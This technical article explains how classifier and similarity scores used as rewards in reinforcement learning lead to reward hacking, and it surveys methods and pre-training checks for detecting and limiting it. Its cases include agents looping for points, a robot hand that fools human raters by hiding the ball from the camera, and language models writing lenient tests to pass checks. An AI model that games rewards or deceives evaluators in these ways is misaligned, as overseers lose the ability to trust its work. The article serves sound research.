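# Proxy metrics in narrow training loops: how classifier and similarity scores used as rewards produce unintended behaviour

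## How training on a single score works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more frequent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the field as a general framework for making sequences of decisions with limited information, where consequences may come late. Many language model training loops are simpler. The model writes one complete answer, gets one score for it, and starts again.

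Developers often use such loops for goals that no formula can measure directly, like courteous replies or faithful summaries. They instead reward a computable proxy, such as a classifier's score or similarity to a reference answer. The proxy often works well enough. When it fails, the score keeps rising while the model's outputs stop improving or get worse.

### Policy, scorer and reward

The model in training is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. A policy might assign 0.7 to "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, 0.2 to "Sydney" and the rest to other answers. Training changes those probabilities. The *scorer* is the program or model that rates each output.

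A *classifier* sorts outputs into categories, usually with a probability for each output. A politeness classifier might give a reply to an angry customer a 0.93 probability of being polite. A *similarity score* measures how close an output is to a reference. Commonly, a separate model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For example, the two-number lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, while lists that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1.

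A *threshold* turns a continuous score into a binary reward, so the policy receives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With the threshold at 0.8, a reply scoring 0.93 earns 1, while replies scoring 0.79 and 0.02 both earn 0. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, includes an example. A programmer named Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game *Pokémon Red*, so he rewarded it whenever the current screen differed from every screen in its memory by more than a threshold. The agent left the starting room and then stayed in one corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold, the agent moved on.

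The *proxy reward* is the final number that training maximises, and the *true objective* is what the designers want. For the customer replies, the proxy reward is the classifier's score, and the true objective is a reply that treats the customer decently and solves the problem. A reply that apologises four times and offers nothing could earn a very high proxy reward while falling far short of the true objective.

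### One turn of the loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced a version of the loop that is now in wide use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One turn goes like this:

1. The procedure draws a batch of questions.
2. The policy samples a group of outputs for each question, 64 in that paper. It draws them according to its own probabilities, so they differ.
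3. The scorer rates every output.
4. The procedure compares each rating with the average of its group.
5. The update changes the policy's parameters so that outputs above the average become more probable and outputs below it less.

The next turn samples from the changed policy. Step 4 produces a number called the advantage. For output *i* with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ outputs,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

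where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its point of comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict rewards. The group average makes that network unnecessary, and this was the attraction of GRPO. Both methods also limit how much any one update can gain by changing an output's probability: beyond a set ratio of new probability to old, the procedure gives no further credit for moving in the favoured direction.

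Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, among them the one in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The choice matters with a binary reward, as a group of eight outputs shows:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Pass, no division | Fail, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
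| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

An output gets the strongest push upwards when it is the only one to pass. This is sensible if the output is correct, because a rare correct answer to a hard question carries a lot of information. But if the scorer has passed a bad output, the update reinforces the mistake just as strongly, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the push larger.

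The rows for 0 and 8 also matter because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group whose outputs nearly all get the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them were wrong. So once every output in a group passes by exploiting the same weakness in the scorer, the reward can no longer correct the exploit.

When the scorer rates only finished outputs, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a stock phrase in a passing answer as much as the reasoning that earned the pass. Over many groups, this effect should average out for parts of the output that are irrelevant to the score. But if the scorer rates outputs with the stock phrase slightly higher, the phrase will keep appearing in the outputs that training reinforces.

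### The pull back towards the starting policy

Most versions of the loop add a penalty for moving too far. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares the policy's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ with those of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training began:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

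Suppose the starting model opens half its customer replies with an apology. If training doesn't change that, the divergence on this one choice is 0. If the policy apologises 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, and if it always apologises, about 0.69. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, $\beta$, and subtracts the result from the objective it maximises. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04, so moving from 50% to 90% incurs a penalty of about 0.015, which is small for any habit that reliably raises the score.

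The KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A policy that has learned to solve customers' problems and one that has learned to grovel may be equally far from that model, in which case they receive the same penalty. The penalty can slow the drift towards an exploit, and it helps keep outputs in the region where the scorer is more likely to be accurate, but it contains no information about the true objective.

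Practitioners disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) includes it in its general formula but notes that recent work argues for removing it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse, with error rising during training. The models in those controlled experiments trained from scratch and had no earlier version to return to, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the samples. The result is therefore evidence about the stability of the update, but it provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation of the scorer.

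### Where the score and the goal come apart

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^{*}(x, y)$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}(x, y)$ for the proxy reward, given a prompt *x* and an output *y*, and call the difference $r^{*} - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap. The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much harm the proxy does. A scorer that rates every output ten points too high has a large gap but does no harm in a group-relative loop, because subtracting the group average removes the ten points. The harm comes from ranking outputs in the wrong order, and Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's ranking.

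Wrong rankings are hard to avoid because a scorer reduces many properties of an output to one number, so different behaviours get the same score. In the survey's example, a flawed scorer rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, nothing in the reward favours the proof. A binary reward is the extreme case because it has only two values for all possible outputs.

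*Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Some researchers use a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. That definition excludes a policy that games the score while its real quality does not change. The looser definition is more useful for judging a training run, since a rising score with no improvement behind it is already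 a fault.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a training loop, this happens gradually. Wang and colleagues describe high scores and real quality going together early on. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's own training data, where superficial features come to dominate the rating. Careful design can reduce this problem but rarely eliminates it. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant.

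### Flawed scores and leaky environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the score is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that follows the rules but is useless to the designers. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task.

A benchmark in which agents command small armies in the strategy game *StarCraft II* had flaws in both its score and its environment. The designers first rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. This score was flawed because some shields regenerate, so the agents would repeatedly wound an enemy and let it recover instead of finishing it off. In experiments that rewarded victory instead, the agents ran outside the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took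 control of the army, and rewards went up. Victory was the right thing to reward, so the researchers fixed the environment by changing how the boundary worked.

The distinction is useful mainly because it shows whether to fix the reward or the environment, but it is not sharp. If the researchers had penalised agents for handing over control, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour under flawed rewards. A policy that only writes text for a scorer to rate has little environment to exploit, so its failures will mostly be failures of the score. Once a policy can run code or edit files, it can exploit flaws in the environment too. For example, Wang and colleagues list agents that rewrite the tests they have to pass.

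Two early cases in deep reinforcement learning are still the standard illustrations, although there is now also evidence from 2026 models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would track racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The fault was in the scoring, since the training update worked as intended by finding the behaviour that earned the most points. Dharna and colleagues observe that the same reward would probably not have produced the circling if the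 course had lacked the lagoon or had its targets elsewhere. Reading the reward function alone would therefore not have exposed the flaw.

Six months after the boat race example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a system in which people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices and supplied the policy's reward. In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object, which was a ball in the published clip. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold it. The evaluators approved this because they could not judge depth well in the flat image. The fault therefore lay one step earlier than in the boat race, in the human judgments used to train the reward model. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge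 distance.

### What makes a loop narrow

A training loop is narrow when it has one task, one scorer and no other source of correction. Because there is only one task, the policy loses no reward for habits that would do damage on other tasks. No second scorer offsets the first one's errors, and without outside correction those errors persist as the policy changes.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested that last condition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the clip-comparison system. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model was trained on the policy's current behaviour. In one variant they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, and performance was poor. On *Pong*, the frozen reward model sometimes captured only part of the true objective, and the policy maximised that part. The resulting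 agent had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a narrow training loop in which a language model was trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions with a single reward model. The paper notes that an old reward model may no longer be adequate as the policy changes. In an iterative version, the researchers retrained the reward model on fresh outputs from the policy, mixed with 10% of earlier data. They also reset the reference policy to the current one at each iteration, so the KL penalty no longer measured the whole distance from the original model.

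Fresh feedback helps only if it can reveal the error. The system that produced the grasping hand also asked people for new comparisons during training, but they still misjudged the grasp because they saw every attempt from the same camera view.

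## Choosing the scorer and testing it before training

A scorer is usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, a measure of similarity to some reference, or a judge model that applies a rubric (a weighted list of criteria). Rubric judges also make errors, which the section on held-out evaluators covers. A mathematical result limits how much safety any choice of scorer can provide.

### What no scorer can guarantee

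Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

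A training run that moved from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score while making the outputs worse. If no two such policies exist, the score and the true reward are an *unhackable* pair, meaning that raising the score can never lower the true reward.

Almost no useful proxy has this property. Across all stochastic policies, which can spread their probability over outputs in any way, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. A constant proxy provides no training signal, and a designer who could already compute the true ranking would not need a proxy.

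The reason is that average reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state. To get the average reward, one multiplies each visit count by the reward for that action and adds up the results. When a model writes a single answer to a prompt, the visit count of an answer is just its probability, so

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Suppose a customer-service model can give only three replies:

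| Reply | True reward | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem politely | 10 | 1 |
| Apologises and offers nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Insults the customer | 0 | 0 |

This classifier never ranks a worse reply above a better one. Its only fault is that it gives the first two replies the same score. A policy that solves the problem 90% of the time and insults the customer the other 10% gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 9. A policy that always apologises and offers nothing gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 4. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but more than halves the true reward.

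Besides breaking the tie, a safe scorer has to get the distances between outputs right as well as their order. If the best reply scores 1 and the insult scores 0, the empty apology must score exactly 0.4, because its true reward lies four tenths of the way from worst to best. With any other score, the proxy would wrongly rank some mixture of the best and worst replies against the apology. Training a classifier to give yes-or-no answers does not require it to get these distances right.

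The theorem no longer applies if there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and never randomises. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Small changes in the true values, which designers rarely know precisely, can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

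Language models sample from probabilities, so a finite set of policies describes them poorly. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not make a proxy unhackable, because both sets still contain every sufficiently small adjustment of some policy, which is all the proof requires. The same argument applies to a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model.

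The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair counts as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that make it so, and a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Testing a scorer therefore means finding out which bad outputs it overrates and how easily the policy being trained could learn to produce them.

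### Success classifiers in robot learning

It is often easier to recognise success than to write a formula for it. A robot's designer can photograph a mug standing on a coaster, for example, but would struggle to define that outcome in terms of pixels. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe how a classifier can fill the gap. A person supplies example images, and a neural network learns to estimate the probability that an image shows success. The robot's reward for reaching state $s$ is then

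$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s).$$

The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the policy gets a useful training signal before it has ever succeeded.

The classifier learns from a fixed set of images, so the policy can drift into states unlike any in that set, as described earlier. Training then favours the states that the classifier scores too highly. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier avoids this problem only if its failure examples cover the entire state space, which is rarely feasible.

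Their solution was to ask a person about states the policy had reached. At regular intervals, the program picked the state with the highest predicted probability of success from those visited since the last query. The person said whether it was a success, and the program trained the classifier further with the new label. A common alternative, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, worked less well. The aim was to remove false positives, and only states with high scores can be false positives.

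Singh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method called VICE (variational inverse control with events), which needs no further labels from a person. VICE retrains the classifier to tell the original success images from the states that the policy visits, treating all of those states as failures. They compared a fixed classifier, each method on its own and the two together on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Each task came with 80 images of success. The person answered 25 queries for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book into a gap on a shelf. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials:

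| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten trials. It is less clear how much of the fixed classifier's failure came from the policy exploiting it. In a simulated door-opening task, training with the fixed classifier failed in nearly every run, but so did training with a correct reward given only for success. Some tasks are hard to learn when rewards are rare, so the retrained classifiers may have helped partly by giving a smoother signal.

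These results are now mainly of historical interest. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers, and every new task needed its own set of success images. Researchers have since increasingly used large pretrained models that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction, so a sentence can replace the success images. The idea of collecting labels on the policy's own outputs has lasted better. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar approach, in which the reward model is retrained on fresh outputs.

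### Similarity to an instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, examined this newer kind of scorer. A vision-language model turns both images and text into embeddings in the same space. An agent playing a game receives instructions such as "climb down the right ladder", and its reward at each step is the cosine similarity between its recent behaviour and the current instruction:

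$$r = \frac{E(\tau) \cdot E(l)}{\lVert E(\tau) \rVert \, \lVert E(l) \rVert}$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's recent trajectory, $l$ is the instruction and $E$ is the embedding. If the embedding model places a failed attempt near the instruction, the agent is rewarded for failing.

Huang and colleagues describe two patterns of false positives. In what they call *state entanglement*, the score reflects surface resemblance rather than the resulting state of the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the outcomes are very different. In *composition insensitivity*, an agent may earn a high score for completing only part of a task or doing the parts in the wrong order. For example, it may be rewarded for picking up a tool when it was told to pick up the tool and then fix a machine, or for maintaining a machine before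 switching it off when it was told to switch it off first.

To test for these patterns, the researchers took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered one side of each so that the trajectory no longer fulfilled the instruction. They played trajectories backwards and added "do not" to instructions. They also joined two matching pairs, then swapped the order of the parts on one side or cut one part off. The similarity should have dropped sharply, but it stayed high, even though the models had seen similar mismatched pairs as negative examples during fine-tuning.

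The effect on training was harder to isolate. The researchers trained agents on the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a navigation task in Minigrid and the survival game *Crafter*. Agents with a similarity reward did worse than agents rewarded for reaching novel observations, and worse even than agents that received only the game's own rare rewards. Before training, about 98% of the *Crafter* validation trajectories that the scorers accepted were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' own behaviour then gave the scorers unfamiliar inputs, on which false positives were common. This is plausible, but *Crafter* is weak evidence for it, because the researchers also found that their fixed sequence of instructions hindered the agents, for instance by not covering what to do when zombies attacked.

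A separate experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge* gives clearer evidence. It replaced the vision-language model with a simulated scorer that read the agent's position directly from the game, so that one kind of error could be added at a time. All the agents in the comparison also received a reward for novelty. Without any instruction reward, they always reached the goal. An accurate instruction reward kept the success rate at 100% and made learning slightly faster, but two kinds of false positive made the agents do worse than they did with no instruction reward. When the scorer also gave a small reward for getting near each target, success fell to 73.3%. When it ignored the order of the instructions, success fell to 16.7%, because the agents kept walking towards the exit, which earned the reward for the final instruction, without first collecting the key that opens the door.

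The proposed remedy, *BiMI* (binary mutual information), has two parts. The first replaces the continuous similarity with a single payment when the similarity passes a threshold. The researchers calibrate the threshold on known matches, with the aim of letting at least 90% of them through. The second part subtracts $p(l)$, the fraction of steps at which instruction $l$ appeared fulfilled under the previous version of the policy:

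$$r_{\text{BiMI}} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \geq \text{threshold}] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The term in bold is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. If an instruction appeared fulfilled at 30% of steps, a pass now earns 0.7. A pass earns very little if the instruction appeared fulfilled at almost every step, which suggests a fault in the scorer.

The table shows agents' scores for how reliably they completed the subtasks. Of the study's two similarity scorers, Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, while ELLM- compares changes over the trajectory.

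| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma* | Minigrid | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

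BiMI improves on the raw similarity reward in Minigrid, where the Pixl2R score triples. But a designer could also leave out the similarity reward and use novelty alone. Compared with novelty alone, BiMI plus novelty is much better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about equal in Minigrid and considerably worse in *Crafter*. The subtraction does particular harm in *Crafter* because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water, and earns less for them the more often it does so. A designer should therefore check whether frequent success is suspicious in the task before penalising it. Huang and colleagues caution that they chose games with very rare rewards and long sequences of actions, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

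### Similarity to a corpus

A similarity scorer can also cause trouble even when every output it passes is acceptable. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a small recurrent network to write sentences like those in a collection of books. They first trained it to predict the next word in 500,000 short sentences, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for sentences that resembled the collection.

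The researchers compared two rewards. The older kind, BLEU, counts how many of a sentence's short word sequences (n-grams) also occur in the references. Their new reward used embeddings from the language model BERT, which represent each word together with its context. It did not use the cosine. For each word in a new sentence, the program found the nearest stored example of the same word from the books and scored the match as

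$$\exp\left(-\gamma \,\lVert \phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{stored}} \rVert^2\right),$$

where each $\phi$ is an embedding and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An identical embedding scores 1, and a distant one scores close to 0. Used alone, this reward led the network to repeat common function words and punctuation. Schmidt and Hofmann therefore combined it with BLEU, giving the embedding part a weight of 0.25.

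About 40% of the sentences in the books contained direct speech, compared with 95% of the network's sentences after training on the combined reward and 99% after training on the n-gram reward alone. A typical output was "vinnie, i'm scared", which would be fine in a novel. The fault showed only across many outputs, most of which followed a few templates.

Neither reward could discourage this, because each scored sentences one at a time. A line of dialogue got the same score whether the rest of the batch contained no dialogue or nothing but dialogue. Once dialogue scored slightly higher on average than narration, producing more of it always raised the average reward. Schmidt and Hofmann added a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, since a policy that maximised similarity alone would settle on a single high-scoring sentence, but they found the balance very hard to strike. When they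 strengthened the bonus, the outputs immediately became extremely random. They attribute the collapse partly to the training method, but a better optimiser would not have removed the incentive to produce more dialogue.

Perplexity under another language model, GPT-2, made the result look better than it was. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, so lower values suggest more natural writing. The network trained on the combined reward reached a perplexity of 118, close to the 111 of real sentences from the books and far below the 944 of the same network trained only on next-word prediction. But the ratio of distinct four-word sequences in its output, a measure of variety, was 0.21, compared with 0.97 for real sentences. A scorer that rates single outputs cannot detect a loss of variety, so a designer who wants varied outputs has to measure variety directly.

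### Checks to run before training

Designers usually know how accurate a scorer is on a validation set, but they also need to know how often it is wrong about the outputs of the policy they plan to train, because its error rate there can be very different. Suppose a classifier passes 95% of good replies and 2% of bad ones. If half of the policy's replies are good, about 98% of those that pass are good. On difficult prompts where only 2% of the replies are good, about half of the passes are false positives, even with the same classifier. An average over all prompts would hide this difference, but calculating the false positives separately for easy and hard prompts would reveal it. A binary reward also reinforces a lone pass on a hard prompt most strongly, as the next section discusses.

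To estimate how many high-scoring outputs are actually bad, one can sample outputs from the starting policy on the actual training prompts and have people label those with the highest scores. Singh and colleagues used the same selection rule during training. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because even if people check 100 passing outputs and find nothing wrong, the share of false positives could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A clean result also applies only to the starting policy, which training will change.

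Some exploits will be too rare to turn up in a sample, so the designer should also look for them deliberately. Huang and colleagues' spoiled pairs are easy to adapt to text. The designer can take a reply that deserves its high score and change "we can refund you" to "we cannot refund you", put the steps in the wrong order, or delete the second half. If the score barely changes, the scorer is not measuring the property that was altered.

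Another good check is to score outputs that take no effort to produce. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used such an output to study models that write tests for their own code. It classed a model's test as harmful if the test passed a placeholder program that only returned 0, rejected a known correct solution or was weaker than the full set of tests. A text scorer should likewise give low scores to an empty reply, a copy of the prompt or one polite phrase repeated ten times, and high scores to replies that experts wrote.

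Neither test would have caught the excess of direct speech, because each sentence was fine in isolation, but comparing groups of outputs might have. The designer can sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy and see which features are more common in the top-scoring tenth than in the full sample. If 40% of all the samples contain dialogue but 60% of the top tenth do, training will probably increase the amount of dialogue. It's best to have a program compare word frequencies too, because the important feature may be one that nobody thought to look for. A later section describes a reward that favoured mentions of goblins, which few designers would check for.

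A designer who knows that an exploit exists also needs to know how soon training will make it common. Deng and colleagues tried to predict this without running the training. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the flaw. The rate at which a model exploited the flaw before training did not alone determine the onset, and some models that began with a higher rate took much longer to reach it. The onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

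Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the language model and tracks only its behaviour. For each training prompt it stores three probabilities: that an output is correct, that it is a hack and that it is something else. At each simulated step it draws outputs according to those probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

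where $S_t$ holds the probabilities for all prompts, $B_t$ is the batch of outputs just drawn and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that are already present. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack that earns a reward on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both from the records of real training runs. It can then simulate a planned run many times and produce a range of likely onset steps.

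Deng and colleagues tested SimHack on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let a model earn full reward by supplying its own lenient tests. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion parameters, none of which had been used to fit it. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the set-ups from earliest to latest onset had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because real runs vary so much that five of them don't reliably predict the next five.

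The averages probably understate both methods' errors slightly, because one of the eight set-ups had an error of exactly zero under each method. Hacking most likely never reached the halfway point in that set-up, since the researchers recorded the final training step as the onset in such cases. Without it, the average errors are about 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack is still more accurate.

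The researchers also used SimHack's predictions to choose four orderings of the training prompts, which they then tested in actual training runs. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the rate of honest correct solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Starting with the easiest prompts, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Sampling more outputs per prompt also led to earlier hacking, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. Delaying hacking gives the designer more useful training before stopping, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

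The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the simulator starts to save computing time once it replaces three full runs. SimHack needs a label for every output in the small runs, which is a bigger obstacle for most narrow loops. At the usual batch size, ten runs of typical length produce roughly 600,000 outputs. Deng and colleagues could label theirs automatically because a full set of tests showed which programs really worked. For a reward based on politeness or similarity, people could label only a small fraction of the outputs, and an automatic label would have to come from a second scorer with its own errors. SimHack also assumes that the planned run uses the same pool of prompts as the earlier ones, and it can predict only exploits that the designer already knows how to detect.

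## Setting the threshold

A designer with a working scorer can use its continuous score as the reward or apply a threshold to make the reward binary. The threshold discards information about how good each output was. This hurts if the information was accurate, but it can help if the scorer's highest ratings are its least reliable.

### What a threshold removes

With a threshold of 0.8, a customer reply scoring 0.81 earns the same reward as one scoring 0.99. Even if the 0.99 reply is much better, the policy can converge on whichever is easier to produce.

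*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measures this drawback on an image task. The policy draws a box around the main object in a photograph, and its score is the area shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size and shape scores 0.75 if it is a seventh of its width too far to one side, and 0.5 if it is a third of its width too far.

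The researchers trained one policy to pass at an overlap above 0.5, one to pass above 0.75 and one on the continuous overlap. They then tested all three at the same three levels. The table gives the share of images on which the policy's preferred box cleared each level:

| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass above 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
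| Continuous overlap | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |

The policy trained with the 0.5 threshold learned to draw boxes just good enough to pass it. Sampling more boxes per image during training did not improve its results at stricter levels, because the reward still did not distinguish between boxes that passed. Training with the 0.75 threshold did not hurt performance at 0.75 or below, so that threshold is sufficient if a product needs no higher quality.

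In this task the score was accurate, since a higher overlap always meant a better box. The experiment therefore shows what is lost by applying a threshold to an accurate score, but it provides no evidence about scores that the policy can exploit.

### Rewarding every threshold at once

Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that an output scores above a threshold $\tau$. The average score is the area under this curve:

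$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

Their method, TailRL, maximises the average of the logarithm instead:

$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

The slope of the logarithm, $1/p(\tau)$, sets the weight of each threshold. A small increase in the chance of clearing a threshold counts twice as much as it would without the logarithm if half of the outputs already clear it, and a hundred times as much if only 1% do. In practice the policy samples a limited group of outputs, and the weight cannot exceed the size of that group.

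The calculation is simple. At every threshold, the procedure divides one unit of credit equally among the outputs that clear it, and each output adds up its credit over all the thresholds below its score. Take four outputs that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All four clear every threshold up to 0.2, so each gets a quarter of that stretch, or 0.05. Three of them share the stretch from 0.2 to 0.4, two share the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6, and the best output gets all the credit from 0.6 to 0.9. Its total is about 0.517. Subtracting the group's average credit of 0.225 gives the advantage. The table compares this with two simpler rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation:

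| Score | Threshold at 0.5 | Continuous score | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.500 | −0.325 | −0.175 |
| 0.4 | −0.500 | −0.125 | −0.108 |
| 0.6 | +0.500 | +0.075 | −0.008 |
| 0.9 | +0.500 | +0.375 | +0.292 |

Under the threshold, the outputs scoring 0.6 and 0.9 get the same push upwards. Under TailRL, only the best output gets one.

With a binary reward, TailRL becomes an earlier method called MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the probability of passing. The researchers used MaxRL for the two threshold policies in the box-drawing test. This made the comparison fair, because only the reward differed, but it also means the test does not show how much a continuous score would help under GRPO. In a separate comparison on the same task, where both methods received the continuous overlap, GRPO did worse than TailRL even when GRPO sampled 1,024 boxes per image and TailRL sampled 16.

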